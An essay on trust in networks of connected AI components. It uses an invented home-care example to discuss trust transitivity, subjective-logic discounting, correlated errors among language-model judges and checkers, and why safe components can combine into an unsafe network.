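# Trust and traceability in interconnected AI systems

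## Interconnected AI systems and what it means to trust them

Many AI systems now take their inputs from other AI systems. For example, one model makes a prediction, another puts it into words, and an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions over several steps, often with software tools) acts on those words. The person who depends on the result usually sees only the final output. Trusting these connected systems raises problems that are absent or milder with a single system.

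### Components and networks

A *component* is an AI model, agent, sensor, database or program that receives information and passes something on. A *network* is a group of components, at least some of them AI, in which the output of one is the input of another. The *information flow* is the path that data take through the network, including every change to the data on the way.

A program that labels photographs of skin moles has one input and one output, y = f(x), and its user can check each label against the photograph. After a few hundred cases, the user has a rough idea of how often the labels are right and which sorts of photographs cause errors. When four components run in sequence, the output is y = f₄(f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))), and a user who sees only y loses most of this ability to judge the output. The user did not choose x, may not know what it was, and cannot see the intermediate results.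 Any component can drop or reword something the next one needed, and its owner can change it without telling the owners of the others. Real networks also branch and loop, so the order of the steps may differ between runs.

Where a network ends is partly a matter of choice. *The Importance of Systems*, a book chapter on trust in computing, defines a system as a set of components, including human users, that one can treat as a single entity for some purpose. By this definition, a customer who buys the service can treat the four components as one system, while the engineers who maintain them can treat each as a separate system. *From Models to Systems* points out that most teaching and research on machine learning looks only at the model, even though machine learning in software products is almost always one component of something larger.

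### An invented example: the home-care network

In this invented example, a home-care service looks after people with heart disease. Each patient wears a sensor, and a risk model uses its readings to score how likely the patient is to need urgent care. A language model writes a short summary of each patient's condition from the score. A scheduling agent uses the summaries to book nurses' visits, and the nurses see only the visit list.

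One day a patient's sensor sends an old reading, taken when the patient was well, without its timestamp. The risk model treats the reading as current and gives a low score. The language model writes that the patient is stable, and the scheduling agent postpones a visit the patient needed. The nurse's list doesn't look odd because it shows only names and times, as usual.

Everything after the sensor handled its input as usual. Perhaps the risk model should have rejected a reading with no date, but its makers and the sensor's makers could disagree about that in good faith.

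### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is a user's expectation that a system will do what the user needs when the user could lose something if it does not. This definition draws on two older ones.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people who work together as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. This vulnerability distinguishes trust from prediction. In the paper's example, employees can predict that their boss will always "shoot the messenger", so they will not risk bringing bad news. Similarly, a nurse who knew that a sensor always loses its timestamps could predict its behavior but would be unwise to trust it.

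*Trustworthiness* is a property of the system rather than its user, and consists of the qualities that would make the user's expectation correct. Mayer and colleagues split it into ability (competence in a particular domain), benevolence (how far the truster believes the other party wants to do them good) and integrity (adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable). Of the three, only ability applies easily to machines. The 1995 definition also covers only parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, and a heart sensor does not act with volition.

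There are several ways around this. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2019), in *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies*, keep all three qualities, map them onto properties of the technology, and add a "chain of trust" that runs through the stages of a system's life cycle. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, discusses the more radical view that AI cannot be trustworthy at all, since it has no mental states and nobody can hold it accountable. Ferrario replies that this view applies expectations from human relationships to AI without showing that they fit, and favours an account based on "contracts", in which a system is trustworthy with respect to a stated property, such as a level of accuracy, if it can maintain that property in use. This account seems more workable for a network. Benevolence and integrity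 then belong to the people who build and run the components, who may be different for each component.

The other source is *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An agent here is any machine or person that acts on someone's behalf. The review adopts a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, while *reliance*, which means acting on a system's output, is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. The home-care nurse may distrust the list but follow it anyway because the service provides no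 other.

People also rely on AI systems to different degrees. *Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of radiologists who use BoneXpert, a program its developers meant to automate the rating of bone age. The survey found that 82% of these radiologists still assess the images themselves to some extent. A log showing that a hospital uses a system is therefore weak evidence of how much the staff trust that system.

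Engineers sometimes use "trust" more widely. *Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (2022), from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineering, formally defines trust as one system's dependence on another together with acceptance that the other is dependable, and allows both to be machines. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) likewise describes reliance among the components inside a system. The scheduling agent does depend on the summary it takes as input, because it cannot book sensibly from a false one. But it has no attitude towards the summary, and "depends on" describes the relationship without implying one.

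*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Both overtrust and distrust cause harm. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. *Trustworthiness and Truthfulness Are Essential*, a column in Communications of the ACM, makes both points about computer systems generally. More trust is therefore not a sensible goal in itself. But a home-care service that persuaded its nurses to ignore the list would lose whatever the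 network gets right, which may be a great deal.

Lee and See describe two other ways trust can be poorly matched to a system. Trust has low *resolution* when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It has low *functional specificity* when people don't distinguish between a system's parts and functions. A nurse who thinks of "the computer" as good or bad has trust with low functional specificity, and a bare visit list seems unlikely to produce any other kind.

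### The argument in four premises

The case that networks pose a special problem for trust can be put as follows.

Premise 1: Justified trust needs evidence about the thing one relies on.

Premise 2: Evidence about components does not automatically cover the network.

Premise 3: Users cannot see the information flow.

Premise 4: When something fails, users cannot tell which part to trust less.

Conclusion: Trust in a network is harder to justify than trust in a single system, and harder to correct after a failure.

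The conclusion compares networks of AI systems with single systems. Single systems are opaque too, so supporting the conclusion requires showing that networks are more opaque to their users than one model is, or that their opacity is harder to remedy.

**Evidence about the thing.** Premise 1 depends on what counts as evidence and on who must hold it. Ferrario's account does not require the nurse to test the network personally, a standard that would leave nobody justified in trusting any complicated machine. On this account, a system has an actual level of trustworthiness at each moment, Tw(t), which nobody knows exactly, and users have a perceived level. A user's degree of belief in the system's trustworthiness is justified if it comes from an assessment process that tends to bring the perceived level into line with the actual one. Users cannot run thousands of penetration tests (simulated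 attacks) or inspect the training data before each decision, so they may have to rely on certificates from auditors and regulators. Ferrario's account allows someone else to hold the evidence, provided that it reaches the user by a reliable route.

It also has to be recent. The designers' estimate dates from the time of design, t₀, but the actual level changes as real-world conditions diverge from the data behind that estimate. In a network of four components, each estimate may date from a different time.

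Mayer and colleagues define trust as independent of the ability to monitor, and Lee and See describe it as a replacement for supervision where direct observation is impractical. A nurse who could check everything would have no need to trust. Premise 1 is consistent with this because it concerns *justified* trust, and a good track record is evidence even if nobody watches today's run. Some of the grounds on which clinicians actually trust AI are harder to assess. Browne and colleagues report that clinicians may trust an AI because they value the brand, and that a respected insider who promotes a system raises colleagues' expectations of it. Under Premise 1, such grounds justify trust only so far as they reflect the quality of the system, and how far they do is an empirical question.

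**From components to network.** Taken literally, Premise 2 needs only one case in which every component passed its own tests and the network still failed. The home-care story describes something close to that, though an invented story can show only that such a case is conceivable. To matter in practice the premise needs more: failures of this sort must be reasonably common, and there must be no dependable rule that takes evidence about each component, plus a description of the connections, and yields a conclusion about the whole. Anyone who rejects the premise owes such a rule. (Whether a user's trust in one system should pass to the next, or is "intransitive", is a separate question.)

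**Seeing the flow.** "Cannot" in Premise 3 has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the nurse cannot see the flow today because this product has no screen for it, and a record of where each piece of information came from might change that. On the strong reading, users could not make use of the flow even if they could see it. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, presents a model of trust that distinguishes the cues a machine provides, the user's perception of them, and the understanding the user then forms. The weak reading concerns missing cues, and the strong one concerns missing understanding. The strong reading has some support in the case of a single model, since a deep neural network often has too many internal nodes for a person to take in even with full access. But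 a network of components has far fewer steps, and a user needs no training in machine learning to understand a line such as "reading taken four days ago". Only experiments with users can decide between the readings, and few have been done. According to the laboratory, fewer than 1% of studies of AI explanation methods involve users interacting with the models.

**Knowing what to blame.** Premise 4 assumes that the user notices the failure, but the nurse may learn of it only when the patient reaches hospital, or never. It also assumes that different faults produce the same visible result, which is very plausible for the home-care network. An old reading, a badly trained risk model, a summary that left out a warning and a scheduling error would all appear on the list as a later visit. Finally, it assumes that the user cannot otherwise tell these faults apart. That could be true of the nurse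 but not of an engineer with access to the logs, so the premise needs to specify whose trust it concerns. Schneier (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, describes a related gap in personal AI assistants, which work from incomplete and inaccurate context with "no mechanism to correct sources of error". Premise 4 is not simply a consequence of Premise 3, because a user could see every step of the flow and still not know which one was wrong.

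### Trusting the system and not only its AI

None of the four premises specifies what the "thing one relies on" is. Vieira's article "Why We Should Trust Systems, Not Just Their AI/ML Components" (*Computer*, IEEE Computer Society, November 2025) gives one answer in its title. On this view, the thing to be trusted is the whole system in use, of which the machine-learning model is one part.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argued for much the same position a month earlier. They observe that as AI makes up more of a system, the people who must vouch for its safety tend to shift their focus from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy. They think this shift is a mistake. Nobody knows exactly how a learned model works, so engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and put safeguards around it: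 external monitors, barriers between parts, backups that work differently from the main component, and a safe state the system can fall back to. They also want engineers to look for failures that come from "overall complexity and coupling" as well as from faulty components.

The home-care case suits this approach unusually well. A few lines of ordinary code that reject any reading without a recent timestamp would have stopped the error, with no improvement to either model. A better risk model might have made no difference, since the score was probably reasonable for the number the model received. The IEEE Computer Society similarly recommends that organisations monitor data freshness as a first-class measure and track how changes in data affect outcomes as well as model scores.

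However, listing in advance every check that a network needs is much harder than thinking of the timestamp check after the accident. Some outputs also can't be checked simply. For example, no short program can establish that a written summary has left out nothing important. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that where AI provides most of a system's function, the checking will probably involve more AI, and they ask that such checkers be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. But Premises 1 and 2 also apply to these checkers, because each one is another component.

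It is also unclear where "the system" ends. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that AI can become so embedded in its social setting that the system extends further than its engineers expected. Browne and colleagues would extend the study of trust in clinical AI to the whole deployment process, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Both are probably right about where failures and trust come from, but under either view Premise 1 requires evidence about a larger system.

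If the object of trust is the whole system, the importance of the other premises changes too. Premise 2 matters more, because most of the available evidence is not about the whole system. Premise 4 seems less serious for the nurse, who only has to decide whether to follow the list, and more serious for the engineers, who have to repair something specific. But the nurse still needs some detail, because someone who trusts the system only as a whole will trust the list equally for every patient on it, including one whose sensor has been sending old readings.

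## Whether trust passes from one system to the next

The nurse in the home-care example may have good reason to trust the scheduling agent, because it has produced sensible visit lists for months. The firm that runs the agent trusts a supplier's language model to write the summaries, and that supplier trusts the risk model to score the patients. May the nurse therefore trust the risk model without having heard of it? Answering yes relies on the inference "A trusts B, B trusts C, so A may trust C". If this inference always held, trust would be *transitive*, as "taller than" is.

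The inference from "A trusts B and B trusts C" to "A trusts C" has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, anyone who trusts B thereby trusts everyone B trusts. On the weak reading, B's trust in C gives A some reason to trust C, and how much depends on the case. Critics of transitivity mostly attack the strong reading, while people who compute derived trust mostly defend the weak one, so they disagree less than it first appears.

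### Trust that nobody agreed to

People working in computer security often assumed that trust was transitive, or offered proofs that it was, meaning that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) objected that such a rule lets B add to the list of things A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge.

Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, developed the objection to treating trust as automatically transitive. Suppose Alice trusts Bob and believes that Rob is a thief. If trust passes automatically and Bob decides to trust Rob, then Alice is trusting Rob too, against her own judgement. If Bob doesn't tell her, she may find out only after Rob has robbed her. Christianson calls this "promiscuous" transitivity and gives a real example from cryptography, where some systems use a tree of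 authorities to certify which key belongs to whom. A user who wants a stranger's key has to accept a chain of certifications that runs up one branch and down another. Under the assumptions this requires, every user has to trust every authority in the tree.

So far this is an argument from bad consequences, and someone could reply that trust really does spread this way, and so much the worse for Alice. The second argument meets that reply by attempting to prove transitivity and finding the mistake. Say that A trusts B about a statement X if, whenever A believes that B says X, A believes X. The attempted proof then runs as follows:

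1. Alice believes that Carol says X.
2. If Bob knew what Alice knows, he too would believe that Carol says X.
3. Bob trusts Carol about X, so he would believe X.
4. Alice trusts Bob's competence, which means that she believes whatever she thinks he believes. So Alice believes X.

The proof must be flawed, because it never uses Bob's honesty and would work just as well if he were a liar. The second step is wrong, since Alice may understand something different from Carol's words than Bob would. In the counterexample, Carol keeps the back-up copy of Bob's secret key, and an emergency forces her to publish or destroy it. She asks Alice to pass on a message that appears to contain the key. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the copy. Alice takes the message literally and ends up with a false belief, although Carol did exactly what Bob trusts her to do and Bob told Alice nothing.

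In a network of AI components, ordinary data formats can produce the same situation as a secret code, without any deceit. The sensor's makers might use a number with no timestamp to mean "last stored value", while the risk model treats it as the current value. The makers could then be right to trust their sensor, but their trust would be of no use to anyone who reads the number differently.

Unlike trust, dependence passes along the chain. If Alice relies on Bob to do something and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. The nurse is automatically exposed to the sensor's failures, but she does not automatically gain any grounds for accepting that exposure. Christianson wants designers to reduce the amount of trust a system requires. If Bob issues a security certificate based on Carol's tests, and anyone with the skill can repeat those tests, Alice can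 check the result and doesn't need to trust Carol. The timestamp check would do something similar for the nurse.

### Doing a job and choosing a source

Trusting a component to do a task differs from trusting it, or the people who run it, to choose where its information comes from. *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang and Bhuiyan, 2008) calls the first *functional* trust and the second *referral* trust. In the paper's example, Alice asks Bob to recommend a mechanic, and he names David. Bob has functional trust in David to repair the car. Alice has referral trust in Bob to recommend a mechanic, which doesn't require her to think he could repair a car himself. Both kinds of trust have a *scope*, the particular quality that the truster counts on, which here is being a good mechanic.

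The inference has force only if every link except the last is referral trust. The nurse has received sensible visit lists for months, which is mainly evidence that the agent books well. It is also evidence, though much weaker, that the firm chooses its suppliers well, since terrible summaries would probably have caused terrible bookings.

Even the right kind of referral trust can mislead someone. Christianson tells a version of the garage story in which Carol, the mechanic, is attracted to Bob and looks after his car exceptionally well. Bob recommends her honestly, from experience, but Alice gets worse service than he did. Similarly, a model supplier might fix faults quickly for its largest customer, so that customer's praise would be of little use to a small home-care service.

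The distinction matters more with AI agents because they can choose their sources while they run. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes agents that call on sub-agents with different tools and memory, and warns that delegation can widen authority unless explicit rules prevent it. Its rules narrow the tools, budget and memory that go with a delegated task. These limits seem sensible and restrict the harm a sub-agent can do, but they don't ensure that its answer is good, since a sub-agent with almost no permissions can still return a four-day-old reading.

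### Computing derived trust

Researchers on the opposing side accept much of this. Jøsang and Bhuiyan explicitly assume that Alice knows of Bob's trust in the mechanic, for example because Bob recommended him, so they are not defending transfer without her knowledge. They want to calculate how much trust should remain after it passes from Bob to Alice.

Their tool is *subjective logic*, a form of probability theory that keeps track of ignorance. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope (2006), in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, treat trust as a belief about how reliable something is, and represent it with an *opinion* made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, where b + d + u = 1. Disbelief stands for evidence against the thing, and uncertainty for missing evidence. The numbers can come from experience. Take r good and s bad observations, and let n = r + s + 2. Then

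b = r/n, d = s/n and u = 2/n.

Seven good observations and one bad one give (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). With no observations at all, u is 1.

To derive A's opinion of C, the method *discounts* B's opinion of C by A's opinion of B. If A's opinion of B is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and B's opinion of C is (b₂, d₂, u₂), then A's derived opinion of C is

b = b₁·b₂, d = b₁·d₂, u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁·u₂.

When B advises A about C, A accepts B's belief and disbelief in C only to the extent that A believes in B. The rest, including A's disbelief in B, becomes uncertainty about C, because a bad adviser's recommendation is not evidence that C is bad. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the formula in the same form, and *PaTAS* (2025) applies subjective logic to trust inside neural networks.

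In the home-care network the opinions have to belong to people or organisations, since the components have no attitudes. Suppose the nurse's opinion of the scheduling firm, as a judge of summaries, is (0.9, 0, 0.1). The firm's opinion of the summaries is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Discounting gives:

b = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

d = 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045

u = 0 + 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

The chain needs another link to reach the risk scores. The firm's opinion must now concern the language-model supplier's skill at choosing a risk model, which is again referral trust. If the new link has the same numbers as the second, the result is (0.729, 0.0405, 0.2305). The table also includes the next link, to the sensor. Its last column shows how many first-hand observations would leave the same uncertainty, calculated by inverting the formula for u.

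| Object of the nurse's opinion | b | d | u | Equivalent first-hand observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's judgement | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 18 |
| The summaries | 0.81 | 0.045 | 0.145 | about 12 |
| The risk scores | 0.729 | 0.0405 | 0.2305 | about 7 |
| The sensor readings | 0.656 | 0.036 | 0.307 | 4 or 5 |

Each added opinion in this chain corresponds to 38 observations, 36 of them good, but the nurse's derived opinion of the sensor is about as uncertain as if the nurse had personally checked it four or five times. Disbelief barely changes, and falls slightly after the second row.

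High disbelief would be a reason to stop using the list, while high uncertainty is a reason to look for evidence closer to the source, perhaps by checking when the sensor last sent data or by calling the patient. A single trust score would not show this difference, because 0.7 could mean either that the sensor often fails or that hardly anyone has checked it.

The opinion also has a fourth number, the *base rate* a, which is the probability one would assign with no evidence. Jøsang and colleagues compute a single estimate as b + a·u. The nurse's estimate for the risk scores is about 0.84 with a base rate of 0.5, and about 0.94 with a base rate of 0.9. The longer the chain, the more the estimate depends on the base rate somebody assumed at the start, and a high base rate can hide how little evidence the nurse has.

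The probability that the whole network gives a right answer depends on how the components' errors combine as well as on how much to trust a recommendation, so none of these numbers is that probability.

### Objections and replies

The most serious practical objection is that opinions that seem independent may share a source. Alice becomes confident that tomorrow will be sunny because several friends say so, but they all saw the same forecast. Subjective logic merges independent opinions by adding up the observations behind them, so it would count that forecast several times unless someone specified that the opinions shared a source. Jøsang and colleagues describe a case they call mass hysteria, in which one person gives an opinion to six others, who also recommend it to one another. Every opinion involved is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). If the last person treats all the paths as independent, the result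 is (0.76, 0.11, 0.13), which is firmer than the original opinion. If the last person counts only the original recommendation, the result is (0.49, 0.07, 0.44).

The home-care network could easily go wrong in this way. Suppose the service adds an alert program that also works from the risk score, and the nurse forms the same opinion, (0.81, 0.045, 0.145), by each route. Merging the two opinions as if they were independent cuts the uncertainty from 0.145 to about 0.08. But the nurse has learned nothing new, because both routes depend on the same score and one stale reading would mislead both.

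Jøsang and colleagues reply with further operators. One averages the evidence instead of adding it when opinions rest on the same observations, which leaves the uncertainty at 0.145 in the nurse's case. Another separates the shared evidence from the rest when the overlap is partial. For paths that share a link, Jøsang and Bhuiyan compare deleting the least certain path with dividing the shared link's evidence between the paths. In the one set of opinions they tried, deletion and the best division gave the same uncertainty, 0.105. The mathematics seems adequate, but all these methods require someone to know that the sources overlap and by how much. Jøsang and colleagues admit that identifying dependence is difficult, and a nurse who sees only a visit list cannot do it.

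The starting numbers are another weak point. Counting good and bad observations works if somebody later learns which outputs were right and the component stays the same during the count. The nurse has probably never observed the scheduling firm choose a supplier, so the 18 good observations in the example are unrealistic. Asking people is easier, but someone must then turn their answers into opinions. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for matching users' trust to a system while it runs, converts ratings of reliability, predictability and self-confidence with a custom formula. If a user gives the top rating on all three, assuming a scale of 1 to 7, the formula yields a belief of 0.7 and a disbelief of 0.3. The user expressed no disbelief; the 0.3 comes from a constant in the formula. *CRiDiT* then combines this opinion with one based on behaviour, using weights its designers also chose. The testbed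 can still be useful, but when the first figure is this uncertain, giving the result at the end of a chain to three decimal places overstates its precision.

Trust is also specific to a task. People who trust a friend to repay $10 may not trust the same friend to mind a baby. Subjective logic addresses this by giving every opinion a scope and chaining only opinions whose scopes match. This is right in principle, but it leaves less evidence for each opinion, so the temptation to include observations from outside the scope will be strong. If only four of the firm's 38 observations concern patients whose sensors report irregularly, the uncertainty about the summaries for those patients is 2/(4+2), or about 0.33, before any discounting.

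The choice of formula also matters. Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, consider an analyst who receives reports from sensors with a history of random failures. They require that if a sensor reports something with complete certainty, the analyst's opinion of the report should equal the analyst's opinion of the sensor. Standard discounting doesn't meet this requirement because it turns disbelief in the source into uncertainty. If the analyst's opinion of the sensor is 0.7 belief, 0.2 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, the opinion of the report becomes 0.7 belief, 0 disbelief and 0.3 uncertainty. On one measure of accuracy, their alternative operators scored about the same as the standard ones, with a clear advantage in one case. On another measure, they were closer to the truth in all but one case. The requirement is debatable, though, because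 a sensor that fails at random gives no information when it fails, which looks more like uncertainty than like evidence that its report is false.

Jøsang and colleagues had themselves proposed alternatives, one of which gives more weight to the base rate. It matches intuition when a stranger asks the way to a good mechanic in a town famous for honesty, but it can also produce a belief of 0.99 about the mechanic when the stranger has no evidence about the adviser except the town's reputation. They suggest using it, if at all, only for the last link. Researchers have not settled on a definition. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which tested language models' understanding of trust, found that the models had much more difficulty with conditional transitivity and with combining trust values than with other properties. It suggests that the lack of unique definitions may confuse them.

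In *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning* (2012), Jøsang, Ažderska and Marsh acknowledge that all the proposed operators for trust transitivity are "ad hoc" and that any simple mathematical model of transitivity will predict human trust rather poorly. They propose treating a recommendation as evidence and asking how well it supports a hypothesis about the thing recommended.

Ordinary probabilities are enough to show why this helps. Suppose half of all available risk models are sound, and the language-model supplier would recommend 95% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. Its recommendation then raises the probability that a given model is sound from 50% to about 61%. If it would recommend only 10% of the unsound ones, the probability rises to about 90%. The same reasoning fits the garage story, where Bob would have praised Carol however she treated other customers.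 It also clarifies what evidence is needed. The nurse, or someone acting for the nurse, must know how often the supplier rejects bad components, which is harder to find out than whether the supplier is generally competent.

### Trust between organisations

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 practitioners in 12 private organisations that supply, adapt or use large language models. They asked about daily work and relations with other organisations, and avoided raising trust directly until participants mentioned it. They recruited largely through professional contacts, and 48 of the 71 participants worked for model providers. The interviews can therefore show that certain patterns exist, but can't reliably show how common they are.

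One product manager at a customer organisation reasoned almost exactly as in the A–B–C inference. This manager trusted the organisation to have examined the language model properly, and believed that the organisation trusted the provider to build a trustworthy service. Five product managers were reassured that another customer trusted the same service or provider, or used any such service. If those other customers had been reassured in the same way, the shared-forecast problem would arise again among companies.

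Trust also moved from one task to another. An engineer at a provider said that customers' trust in the firm's older AI products "carries over to our new generative AI features." A solution engineer at a customer organisation said that years of good experience with a supplier's ordinary software was the reason for accepting its language models. A supplier's past conduct is evidence of whether it honours contracts and responds to customers, but it is much less relevant to whether a new kind of model produces fabricated information. A product manager admitted to blind trust in a long-standing provider and wondered whether it should be "a 'trust but verify' situation".

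Providers also depended on their customers' conduct. One provider's customer-service agent said that somebody should tell people testing early versions about all the limits of the service. The provider lacked the time to do this during test sessions, so it trusted the customer to do it. A product manager at a provider described the general result as an "inherent trust that it is someone else's problem down the line", and said that such problems are sometimes never addressed. Here each party's trust in the next helps cause the failure, because it is why nobody checks.

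Trust did not always pass from one party to the next. Two thirds of the customer organisations expressed distrust of language-model services, often over errors, bias or privacy, and this often held up adoption. But people also went ahead without trust, which Balayn and colleagues attribute to competing interests and a lack of alternatives. Thirteen employees of providers distrusted their employers over the ethics of the services they sold, but stayed because they needed the job. Six employees said that a provider might release a service because it was more confident in the likely profit than in the service. An AI governance officer wanted the company to do more than meet the legal minimum, but accepted that it had to ship quickly to keep its customers, and called this "survival for the company". These cases mostly concern people's dependence on their own employers, so they are weaker evidence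 about customers who use a supplier they distrust. Still, someone who computed an opinion of a supplier from the number of firms that still buy from it would wrongly count any reluctant customers as trusting it.

The chains in the study included more than five organisations and at least twenty individuals. *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, a philosophical paper, argues that few communities come close to the ideal of transitive trust, and those that do tend to be small. Balayn and colleagues also think it unrealistic to expect a customer to have well-informed trust in everyone upstream. They recommend informed trust between close neighbours and "blind" but calibrated trust in distant parties, which relies on the neighbour's own trust in those parties being well calibrated.

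This is a form of referral trust, and probably the best that a home-care service could manage. The service needs evidence of how the scheduling firm selects and rechecks its suppliers, such as examples of models it rejected and why. Contracts can strengthen the arrangement if they make each supplier answer for the one before it. Christianson notes that when parties underwrite one another in this way, they create a notion of trust that really is transitive. But the guarantee passes along only a promise to bear the loss, so the nurse still has to decide whether to visit the patient today.

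## Whether sound components make a sound network

Anyone who rejects Premise 2 needs a rule for drawing conclusions about the network from evidence about its components. Simple rules exist for reliability (how consistently a system does its job), but they rest on assumptions that often don't hold for networks of AI models. Rules for safety are harder to find.

### Four components at 95%

Suppose each of the four home-care components does its job on 95% of runs, and the visit list is right only when all four do. If their failures are independent, the list is right with probability

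0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815.

If the four components each fail on 5% of runs, and their failures are independent, the network fails on about 19% of runs. Depending on how the failures overlap, the network's success rate can be anywhere from 80%, if no two components ever fail on the same run, to 95%, if all four always fail together. The rate for independent failures, about 81%, is close to the bottom of that range.

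The calculation may underestimate the network's reliability, because a slightly wrong risk score will often leave the visit list unchanged. It may also overestimate it, because the 95% usually comes from tests on clean inputs, whereas a component in a network works on whatever the previous component produced. A risk model that scored 95% on freshly timed readings has not been shown to do so on readings of unknown age. If messy inputs lower every component to 90%, the figure for the network, assuming independent errors, falls to about 66%.

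Checks can more than make up for this. Suppose a check after each component catches 80% of that component's errors and rejects nothing correct, and that someone repairs every error it catches. The error rate at each step falls from 5% to 1%, and the network of four components succeeds with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. A single component without a check succeeds 95% of the time, and the network would match that if each check caught about 75% of errors.

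Engineers can check a network's intermediate results, which is an advantage over single systems. A single model that turned sensor readings directly into a visit list would produce no intermediate results, whereas a network produces three, and an engineer can put a different kind of check at each.

It matters, though, that the checks are assumed to repair errors. If they can only stop a run, the network still produces a right list on 81.5% of runs, stops on about 15%, and produces a wrong list on about 3.5%. A nurse would probably prefer a missing list to a wrong one, since somebody can then phone the patients, but the service has to pay for those calls.

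### Checks that share the errors they look for

The 96% figure holds only if each check catches 80% of the errors its own component makes in use. Suppose the service tests its checker on errors from many different models, and it catches 80% of them. The service then installs the checker beside a component that runs on the same model as the checker, where it catches only 30%, and the network's reliability falls to about 87%. Components that fail together don't make a chain less reliable, and even help slightly, but a check that fails together with its component misses the component's errors.

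Most of the evidence on how often language models fail together comes from panels of models that vote on an answer. A panel differs from a check inside a network, but the benefit of both depends on one model being right when another is wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

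n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A third of the items came from those that people disagreed about most, so "wrong" sometimes means only that the models sided with a large minority. But the panel was worth just 2.0 judges on a quite different task, choosing the better of two answers.

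Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. If all 17 were real failures, no method of voting or choosing between these models could have scored above 94.8% on these problems.

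A second model is a better checker than a second run of the first model, but its errors are far from independent of the first model's. For rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. On questions of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

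Changing the kind of check may work better. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks reasoning step by step with two AI judges that assess a solution as a whole. Between them, the three methods made errors on 15 problems, but at least one method caught the error on 13 of those. Fifteen problems are too few to say much about how often this works, but the idea is plausible. The timestamp check from the home-care example is a more different kind of check, since it uses a few lines of ordinary code that have none of a language model's tendencies.

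Adding a different risk model does not protect against errors in data that both models use. One stale reading would distort both models' scores, just as it would distort a single score and mislead the nurse by both routes. A useful check here therefore needs its own data source.

### Safe components that are unsafe together

A network can do its job reliably and still be able to produce a forbidden result. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that checking each component for forbidden results is not enough to rule them out for the network.

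The proof represents a component by its set of capabilities. Rules state which capabilities, when all of them are present, make another one available. The *closure* of a set, written cl, is everything one can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera's theorem is that two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one, and the smallest example has two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden result f, and a single rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then:

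cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

In the home-care network, the language model's summaries might mention that a patient will be in hospital until Friday, and the scheduling agent holds every patient's address. Neither component can produce a list of empty homes alone, but together they can produce one that would be valuable to a burglar.

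Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. The same thing happens in Horn clauses, a standard form of logical rule, and in Petri nets, diagrams of processes that run side by side. Security researchers have studied for decades how people combine permitted powers to gain a forbidden one. Spera claims that the precise application to AI agents is new.

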